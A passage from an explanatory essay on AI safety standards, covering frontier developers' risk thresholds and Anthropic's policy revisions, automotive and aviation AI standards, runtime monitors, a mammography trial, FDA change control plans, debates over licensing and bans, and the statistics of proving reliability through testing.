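Every developer followed the rule, but the risk rose by 80 per cent. If they had all measured from the original 100, the total could not have passed 105.

One careless release can do the damage faster. If one company releases a model with no safeguards, a second company can argue that removing its own would make little difference, because attackers can already use the first model. Once the second company removes its safeguards, the first can use the same argument against adding any. Both would be right that acting alone would barely reduce the risk, even though they could reduce it a great deal together.

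Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make the problem easier to see, but they do not cap the total risk.

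### When a company rewrites its own threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can move it when a model gets close. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In the first, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

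Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that its most capable models are safe, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

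Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. The careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

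The argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it. If each company gives up its promise to pause because the others might not pause, none of them will pause. Anthropic also profits from continuing, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a pause would do more harm than good.

Some revisions correct faults. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that its research threshold would not be met if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then stay steady instead of accelerating. Others reduced the company's obligations. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and its reasons for them, so outsiders can at least judge each one.

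California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts some limits on how developers rewrite their safety frameworks. A developer must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But because the law holds developers to commitments they write themselves, it gives them a reason to promise less.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise are also a good argument for a common standard. If no company can reasonably be expected to stop alone, someone else has to set the threshold and apply it to all of them. Anthropic broadly agrees, and its policy says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that, in the shorter term, standards organisations and auditors could do this through voluntary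 arrangements.

A company can still choose to stop when no binding promise requires it to. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up, though he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress would still seem fast. On 30 November he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic can end the pause whenever it decides to, unless one of the two situations in its policy applies.

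## The view that standards should be written for each use of AI

A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of how people use it. Many safety engineers would rather base standards on the use, because they think safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. Suppose an image-recognition model gets one picture in a thousand wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. In a phone's photo album, it would misfile a few pictures, but in a car that brakes for whatever the model recognises, it could kill someone.

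Standards are also easier to write for a known use. Carmakers, airlines and hospitals have decades of accident records, so standards committees in those industries know most of the ways people get hurt. A car's technology may change every year, but hitting a pedestrian remains a hazard. A committee can also require the maker to state the conditions in which a car will drive itself, such as motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. The maker then has to show that the car is safe in those conditions and prevent it from driving itself in any others.

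The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, considers this limit critical. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), it advises engineers to use an AI system only in the environments and contexts in which they have validated it. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, by the company's own analysis, but that record comes from particular roads in particular cities.

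### Harm without a fault

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a car can also cause an accident when every part works as designed. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway.

ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm and distinguishes two weaknesses that can cause it. The specification may be incomplete, for example because nobody included an uncommon road sign, or the technology may not be good enough, as when a sensor's range is too short. Either weakness can go unnoticed until the car meets what the standard calls a triggering condition, such as a sign at an awkward angle. According to ISO, these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

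Engineers who follow the standard first identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, perhaps using traffic statistics. They then look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control back to the driver. They test the car in the dangerous situations they know about. They must also estimate the risk from situations they haven't thought of, and long road trials and simulation can help with this. After the car goes on sale, they keep watching for new problems.

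The standard also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car steers itself. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

### What the car standards add for AI

In December 2024, ISO published a companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies to AI in ordinary production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It covers the whole life of the AI component, from safety requirements and training data to design, testing and use on the road. The maker must combine the evidence into an argument that the risk is reasonable, much as UL 4600 requires.

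Suppose a car must not hit pedestrians. Engineers might translate this goal into a requirement that the AI component detect a pedestrian 50 metres away in all but a stated fraction of cases. This leads to requirements for the training data, because if the pictures include few wheelchair users or children at dusk, the component could meet its target on average and still miss them.

What an AI component does determines which of the three car standards it needs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a component that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. That component needs ISO 26262 for faults and ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI. A component that relies on cameras or radar also needs ISO 21448.

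These standards still leave gaps. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compared the main standards with the known weaknesses of deep neural networks, the kind of model that most self-driving systems use to recognise objects. It found that ISO/PAS 8800 was the most comprehensive, but that even together the standards don't fully cover those weaknesses. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from the same day for two new parts, one on concepts and one on general requirements.

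A newer project, an international standard for AI in self-driving cars, would add numerical limits. Chinese and American experts are leading the work, according to the Chinese state media report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that a self-driving system should fail at most once in 10,000 hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI components and driving scenarios. If 10,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, the limit would permit one failure a day across the fleet. Most failures might not cause a crash, so the figure can't be compared directly with aviation's one in a billion.

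### Sorting AI components by their role

ISO and the IEC have also published a report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety systems generally, including those in factories and power plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI components into three classes according to how far engineers can apply ordinary safety methods to them.

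In Class I, the existing standards are enough. In Class II, engineers can fill the gaps in those standards with extra methods, such as more testing or a safeguard around the component. In Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. Parts of the same product can belong to different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

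The report also grades components by how they affect safety. The examples below are for a driverless cart that moves pallets around a warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system, either making decisions (A1) or not (A2) | A network that decides when to make an emergency stop |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers write the braking software |
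| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that makes emergency stops more or less frequent |
| D | Isolated, with no effect on safety | A program that predicts next month's orders |

At level D, engineers can use any class of AI, including one that keeps learning in operation. At levels A to C, the scheme allows only components that finished learning during development. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition explains that a model that keeps improving gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

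TR 5469 is only informative, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples, and comments on a draft of it closed in April 2026.

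### A monitor that can stop the cart

Engineers can often make a learned component safer by moving the safety decision out of it. Suppose a neural network chooses the cart's route and speed from camera images. Nobody can verify the network, so the engineers add a much simpler program, called a runtime monitor, with its own laser scanner. Several times a second, the monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the cart needs to stop:

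d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the cart's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate at which they slow the cart. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs:

4 × 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 6 metres

The engineers add a metre as a margin. If anything comes within 7 metres, the monitor cuts the power and applies the brakes, and the network can't override it. The safe state is a stationary cart. The monitor works regardless of why the network failed to slow down, and its code is short enough for engineers to check every line.

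The monitor has to detect danger while the cart can still reach the safe state. If it triggered the brakes only when an obstacle was 4 metres away, the cart would travel 2 metres before they acted and hit the obstacle at about 2.8 metres per second. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second would cover almost 4 metres before it stopped, so where people walk, the monitor has to trigger the brakes at about 11 metres instead of 7.

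The monitor must also detect when its assumptions are false. On a wet floor, the brakes might be only half as effective, and the cart would need 10 metres to stop even for a stationary obstacle. The engineers can give the monitor a way to detect wet floors, or have it assume the worst floor in the warehouse. It should treat a dirty scanner or missing data as a reason to stop. A scanner at ankle height may miss a load sticking out from a shelf, however carefully the engineers have checked the program.

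Some monitors check a network's inputs instead of its outputs, and intervene when an input is unlike the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data. The network's own confidence is not a reliable guide either, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. A monitor may also use AI, but then engineers have to justify treating it as independent of the network it checks.

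With the monitor in place, the network is at usage level C, because the network only affects how often the monitor has to act. If the network would cause a collision once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent one in every 10,000 of those collisions, the cart will hit something about once in 10 million hours. This assumes that whatever makes the network fail does not also make the monitor fail, which is why the monitor has a separate scanner.

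*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar monitor for cars, to provide the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires. The monitor would also record each violation so that engineers could improve the AI model or the safety rules.

The method only works if engineers can describe the danger with a simple rule and the system has a safe state it can switch to. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup controller that can keep it flying. If the limits are too strict, the monitor makes most of the decisions and the AI adds little. Hospitals can't use the method to catch tumours their software has missed, because no simple rule exists for detecting them.

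### Aircraft and robots

Aviation has strong regulators and a long history of certifying software, but it still has no finished standard for machine learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in 2027.

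The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March. EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that helps a person, AI that acts under a person's oversight, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention. The evidence it expects depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. If someone independently checks everything a software tool produces, the tool may not need approval of its own. But EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. The person needs suitable training, useful alerts and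 a workable way to take over.

Robots are harder to fit into standards for particular uses. ISO updated its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Those robots usually do a small number of known tasks in a factory, where engineers can plan the layout and train the staff. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing rules for robots are ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning. A household robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will fall, and no committee could list every mistake of this kind.

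Perlo and colleagues also complain that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules overlap in confusing ways. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, with industry standards to provide some clarity until legislation catches up.

### A trial in breast screening

When the use is fixed, researchers can sometimes test an AI system as rigorously as a drug. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

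The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
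| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row comes from dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers in the group:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

The women screened with AI had no more false alarms than those screened without it. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to the medical news service ecancer.

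Finding more cancers does not prove that the women benefited, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. The interval cancers are a better test. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this could have been chance, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent. It passed, so the trial gives good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers, though it did not test whether AI saves lives.

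This was possible because the software had one job, so the researchers knew what it would replace, which mistakes mattered and how long they would take to appear. The result applies most directly to the same software in a similar screening programme. A clinic with different scanners or less experienced radiologists would need some evidence of its own.

### Approving updates in advance

The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared more than three years later. A software company may release several new versions in that time. If every version needed its own trial, patients would always get old software, but if new versions needed no trial, people could trust an untested version because an earlier one did well.

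The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. The maker submits a plan along with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again.

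Suppose a company sells software that reads mammograms, and wants to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. Its plan might require the company to test every version on 10,000 images never used for training. The company could release an update only if the share of cancers detected fell by no more than one percentage point for any scanner. If it wanted the software to read ultrasound scans or work without a radiologist, it would have to apply again, because either change would alter the use the FDA had reviewed.

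Small losses could add up over several updates, just as small increases in marginal risk can, so a good plan compares every new version with the original. Similarly, a company that seeks approval by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must by law compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes were made under the plan. This limits the "predicate creep" that has been a problem with other medical devices.

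A change control plan suits a company that controls its model and can predict how it will change. A company that builds on someone else's language model may not know what the next version will do. It can ask the supplier to keep the old version available until it has tested the new one, but a small customer may not have the power to insist.

### When a model has no fixed use

The obvious objection is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may write a poem, explain a medical test and repair a database. An AI agent, which carries out tasks through other software, can also choose steps that nobody planned. Such a mixture of activities has no accident record and no human benchmark equivalent to a pair of radiologists.

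Supporters of standards for each use reply that whoever deploys the model can give it a fixed use. Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to handle repeat prescriptions. The agent can read one patient's record at a time and request a repeat, but it cannot access the rest of the pharmacy's systems. Before any order goes through, a short conventional program compares the drug, dose and date with the prescription on file and rejects any order that doesn't match.

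The agent may run on a model that can do thousands of other things, but in this use it can do very little. The pharmacy can test it on past requests and look for remaining hazards, such as a patient who has become allergic to the drug since the doctor prescribed it. The pharmacy can also answer the questions that EASA suggests regulators ask about an AI system in aviation, including what task the system supports, what its limits are and what it should not be used for.

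This answer works well for many businesses, and it puts the duty on the organisation that knows the setting best. It works less well for a chatbot that a developer offers to the public for any purpose. The developer could restrict the chatbot to a few uses, but would lose much of what customers pay for. Household robots have the same problem, since a robot that could only fold towels would be safer but far less useful.

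Standards for particular uses also do little about people who want to cause harm. A terrorist can ask a model for help with a weapon outside any setting that a standards committee has approved. ISO 21448 can leave deliberate abuse to other rules because a car's main hazards are accidents, but for frontier models deliberate abuse is one of the main dangers. The pharmacy can stop its agent from changing a dose but can't stop a thief from copying the underlying model's weights, so the developer needs safety requirements too.

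## The view that safety standards are premature or too weak

All of these proposals depend on being able to tell whether a system is safe enough, and there is no agreed way to do that for the most capable models. Some critics conclude that committees should wait until the science improves. Others think standards are the wrong tool for the most serious questions. They want legislatures to decide what people's rights require, or governments to keep dangerous systems off the market until someone can show that they are safe.

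### The case for waiting

In *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna 2023), several experts described their work on the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. One of them, David Filip, who also led an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, said that committees should first define a property such as robustness and then work out how to measure it. He said it makes sense for a law to require a certain level only after both steps. The EU wrote its requirements before the committees had finished the definitions and measurements.

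A premature standard can entrench a poor method. Boiler makers fitted lead plugs before engineers understood why boilers exploded. If a code from that time had required the plugs, inspectors would have spent years checking them while the explosions continued. Today's AI tests may be no better than those plugs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

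AI standards have also been vague. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that the European Commission's research centre examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. The paper contrasts them with the Commission's rules for medical tests that diagnose diseases such as HIV. Those rules state how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should perform them, and what results count as a pass.

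A weak standard can do harm even if it catches some bad products. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are unsafe, and a certification test catches 8 of them and passes all the others. Only 12 of the 92 certified systems are unsafe, so the certificate is worth something. But customers may trust it too much. If they used each system 1,000 times a year before certification and use each certified one 2,000 times, the number of times they rely on an unsafe system rises:

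before: 20 × 1,000 = 20,000

after: 12 × 2,000 = 24,000

Vague rules also favour large firms, which can afford lawyers to interpret them. Pouget and Zuhdi warn against repeating the experience of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose unclear requirements and compliance costs fell hardest on small and medium-sized companies. If compliance costs €300,000, a company with €1 billion in revenue spends 0.03 per cent of that revenue on it, while one with €2 million spends 15 per cent.

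Bisconti and Galisai accept that the methods are immature but want standards anyway, because without them every company has to invent its own proof of safety and assessors can't compare one company's evidence with another's. They would require an AI system's measured properties to stay stable, even if its answers vary. For example, if one laboratory runs a test 20 times and finds that a chatbot refuses between 96 and 98 per cent of dangerous requests, a second laboratory should get a similar range. Where nobody knows the right pass mark, a standard could require the company to release the system to a few users at first and watch for signs of harm.

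Filip's order of work is compatible with much of this, because committees can also publish definitions and measurement methods as standards. The case for waiting is strongest for pass marks and certificates, which signal to the public that a system is safe enough.

### Why standards rarely constrain the leaders

Even a mature standard might do little about the most dangerous systems. As Cihon evidently pointed out in his reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, standards spread the leading developers' practices to other developers but rarely change what the leaders do.

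The scores for developers' safety frameworks give a rough idea of the problem. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 54 per cent. A standard based on that combination would improve on even the leading developer's policy, but a committee could not close the remaining 46-point gap by copying AI companies. It would have to adapt practices from industries such as aviation or invent new ones.

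Cihon thought a dedicated standards body could help with this problem, and he suggested regularly surveying safety experts on which practices were mature enough to standardise. The survey would also weaken the case for waiting, because committees could start with the practices experts considered ready.

### Questions a technical committee should not settle

The AI Act uses Europe's system of product standards, which covers objects such as trampolines and children's chemistry sets, to protect people's rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected to this in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, calling standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". Even technical safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, yet the European Parliament has no binding veto over them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius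 also warned that courts might find that the Commission had unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private bodies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) compares AI with child car seats. The American standard for car seats is so detailed that it gives the temperature for washing the test dummy's clothes, and engineers understand the relevant tests well. But defining a "representative" dataset is a legal and moral question as well as a mathematical one.

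James Davenport, a British member of the European committee, gave Galvagna the example of hiring software that shortlists 100 people from 700 male and 300 female applicants. If it must choose equal numbers of men and women, it shortlists about 17 per cent of the women and 7 per cent of the men. If the shortlist must reflect the pool of applicants, it contains 70 men and 30 women, 10 per cent of each group. Davenport said that no British or EU law specified which was right, and that it was unreasonable to expect a committee to answer a question that lawmakers had avoided.

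Many of the committee's experts therefore agree with its critics. Filip said a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers a machine kills, but not how much privacy a worker should give up to be safer. Ansgar Koene, another member, said the experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and write procedures instead. Those procedures can leave each company to choose its own threshold, as the hiring company did in the audit example.

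This objection is about who sets the limit, and a public authority could set it instead. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could, for example, require an investigation whenever a job-evaluation system consistently scores one group 20 per cent lower than another. The United States already has a similar rule of thumb for employment discrimination. Once an authority has set the limit, engineers can write a standard for measuring whether a system stays within it.

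### Licensing and prohibition

Medicine also involves hard value judgements, but it does not rely on standards alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that regulators assess new drugs before approving them, and that courts can hold someone responsible for harm even if they followed a standard.

AI licensing could work like drug approval. A developer could not release a system until a public authority approved it. The authority could refuse because the evidence was weak, without having to prove that the system was dangerous, so uncertainty would count against the developer. Licensing would also bind the leading developers, even if no standard yet required anything new of them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

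People who favour a ban want governments to forbid the most capable AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. Their case rests on how bad the first accident could be. Boiler engineers learned from thousands of explosions, each of which affected one factory or ship. If a frontier model could cause a catastrophe that nobody could contain or reverse, governments could not wait to learn from accidents before writing rules. Supporters of a ban also object that a release standard would imply that a developer may release such a model if it follows the right steps.

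The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that more than 300 public figures, including over ten Nobel laureates, have called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Red lines are limits on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for, so a government could support them without banning the most capable models outright.

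Licensing and bans both have serious drawbacks. They would delay or block some safe and useful systems. A licensing authority with no reliable way to judge safety might refuse everyone, or approve whichever developer argued best. If only one country banned advanced models, developers elsewhere could continue, which is why the red-lines campaign calls for an international agreement.

### Holtman's reply

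Koen Holtman, a standards expert who has served on the European committee, argues that a standard can keep an unsafe system off the market. He was answering the objection that nobody knows how to verify the safety of a sufficiently powerful AI system. In his view, if the experts can't find a way to verify a particular kind of system, the standard will offer that system no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the developer then can't sell that system in the EU or let people there use it online. Holtman expected the most unpredictable systems to be the easiest cases, because the experts would soon agree that they couldn't verify such systems.

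According to Pouget and Zuhdi, IEC 61508 already recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers can't check AI components as closely as those of ordinary software. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also has a category, Class III, for AI that no known methods can make safe enough.

The AI Act is less strict than this. Holtman acknowledged that it gives developers other legal options, though he said that none would let them avoid expert scrutiny. But *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide that Holtman helped to update in 2025, explains that companies may ignore the harmonised standards and interpret the law themselves. A company whose system could not comply with the standard could therefore still write its own justification. If it was allowed to assess itself, an outside expert might never examine the system unless the authorities investigated.

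Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think companies have less freedom here than the law suggests, because following a harmonised standard is cheaper and legally safer. The lack of a route would therefore still deter some of them. However, these standards are for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. Holtman's argument applies to a frontier model only if someone builds that model into a high-risk system.

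Committees are also under pressure to publish something. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. They also allowed drafts that had passed an earlier vote to skip the final one. Several key people opposed the changes, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Such a deadline gives an expert who thinks no good method exists less time to persuade the others.

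The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when the standards were late. The requirements for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, complains that the delay only gave the EU more time. A late standard is different from one that deliberately offers no route to compliance, but the delay suggests that a government may postpone its deadline rather than let a missing standard keep products off the market.

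Finally, a committee can hide a disagreement behind vague wording. Suppose half its members trust a test for whether a chatbot manipulates people, and half think it is worthless. They could state that no accepted test exists, which would leave the chatbot no way to comply. Or they could require the company to "use appropriate tests and justify the choice", which both sides can accept and almost any company can satisfy. Pouget and colleagues say that a working group may also leave out very controversial material. Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), the committee's chair, listed "standardising at the frontier of research" among its challenges, along with attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards.

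Outsiders may not be able to tell when this has happened. A civil society group complained that the standards bodies do not publish the minutes of their meetings, which led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 the ombudswoman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

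Holtman's argument would be stronger if committees had to record every case where they found no acceptable method and name the systems affected. Legislators could then decide openly whether to allow those systems.

### What happens in the meantime

People who want to delay standards and people who want a ban agree that there is no accepted way to verify the most capable systems, but they disagree about whether developers should be allowed to release those systems in the meantime.

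The answer depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose releasing a system a year early would bring €1 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost €10 billion. Judged only by expected costs, the release is worthwhile if the chance of that accident is below 10 per cent:

€1 billion / €10 billion = 10%

If the accident would cost €10 trillion, the chance has to be below 0.01 per cent. Imperfect tests may be enough to show that a risk is below 10 per cent, but nobody can yet show that a frontier model's risk of catastrophe is below 0.01 per cent. Allowing sales while waiting for better standards is therefore reasonable for software that sorts invoices, because people can find and correct its mistakes, but much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

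Both groups might vote against a weak standard, but they would not benefit equally from defeating it. Developers can generally release a system unless a law forbids it, so without a standard or a ban, the people who want to delay standards and allow releases in the meantime get what they want.

A ban would also need a safety standard. If governments forbid a system until its developer shows that it is safe, someone has to specify what evidence would be enough, and that specification would be a safety standard.

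## Can tests show that an AI system meets a safety standard?

Most developers would offer test results as that evidence. Tests are good at showing that a system is unsafe, because a single serious failure can be enough. To show that it is safe, a developer has to show that failures are rare, and the testing required grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance, p, of failing each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject an explanation that would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest failure rate that survives this check is the one for which:

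(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when p is small the answer is very close to:

p = 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, but not that it is below any smaller figure. A chatbot that handles 3,000 test requests perfectly may still fail once in 1,000. If it fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need over 50 per cent more trials to support the same claim.

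With aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the numbers become absurd:

3 / (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years without a failure among them.

### Two warnings from 1993

Two 1993 papers worked through what this means for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

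Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which testers had removed six faults from a program. On that trend, the testers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken hundreds of thousands of years.

They found an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test takes only about 16 months. Testing this way saves no time for a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it could for many AI systems. A developer running 1,000 copies of a chatbot, each answering in ten seconds, would have three billion answers in less than a year.

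Someone would then have to decide which answers were failures. A person judging one a minute would need 5,700 years. Developers often use a second model as the judge, but if it wrongly rejected 3 in every 1,000 good answers, people would have to recheck nine million answers. They would also need a way to find the bad answers it had accepted.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should expect after a period without failures. If the tester has no other reason to trust the program, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is:

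t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has a 50 per cent chance of getting through another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of getting through another 9,000.

Littlewood and Strigini also explained why testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest are harder to find. In one military-style command system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and ruling this out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

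A boiler that holds at well above its working pressure will almost certainly hold at its working pressure, so engineers can run one severe test instead of observing it through years of use. Software has no equivalent of pressure. Its failures come from particular combinations of inputs, and a program that handles a very difficult input may fail on an easy one.

The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also includes a warning that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw only two choices, neither of them appealing: accept a less demanding target, or keep the target and stop expecting experiments to prove that software meets it.

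### How far a driverless car has to drive

Road deaths are more common than air crashes, so self-driving cars have an easier target. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe:

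3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

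The required distance no longer looks impossible to drive. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

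Even so, the number of deaths alone would be weak evidence of the cars' safety, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over that distance. RAND's 275 million miles is also enough only if nobody dies, and with one death the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles.

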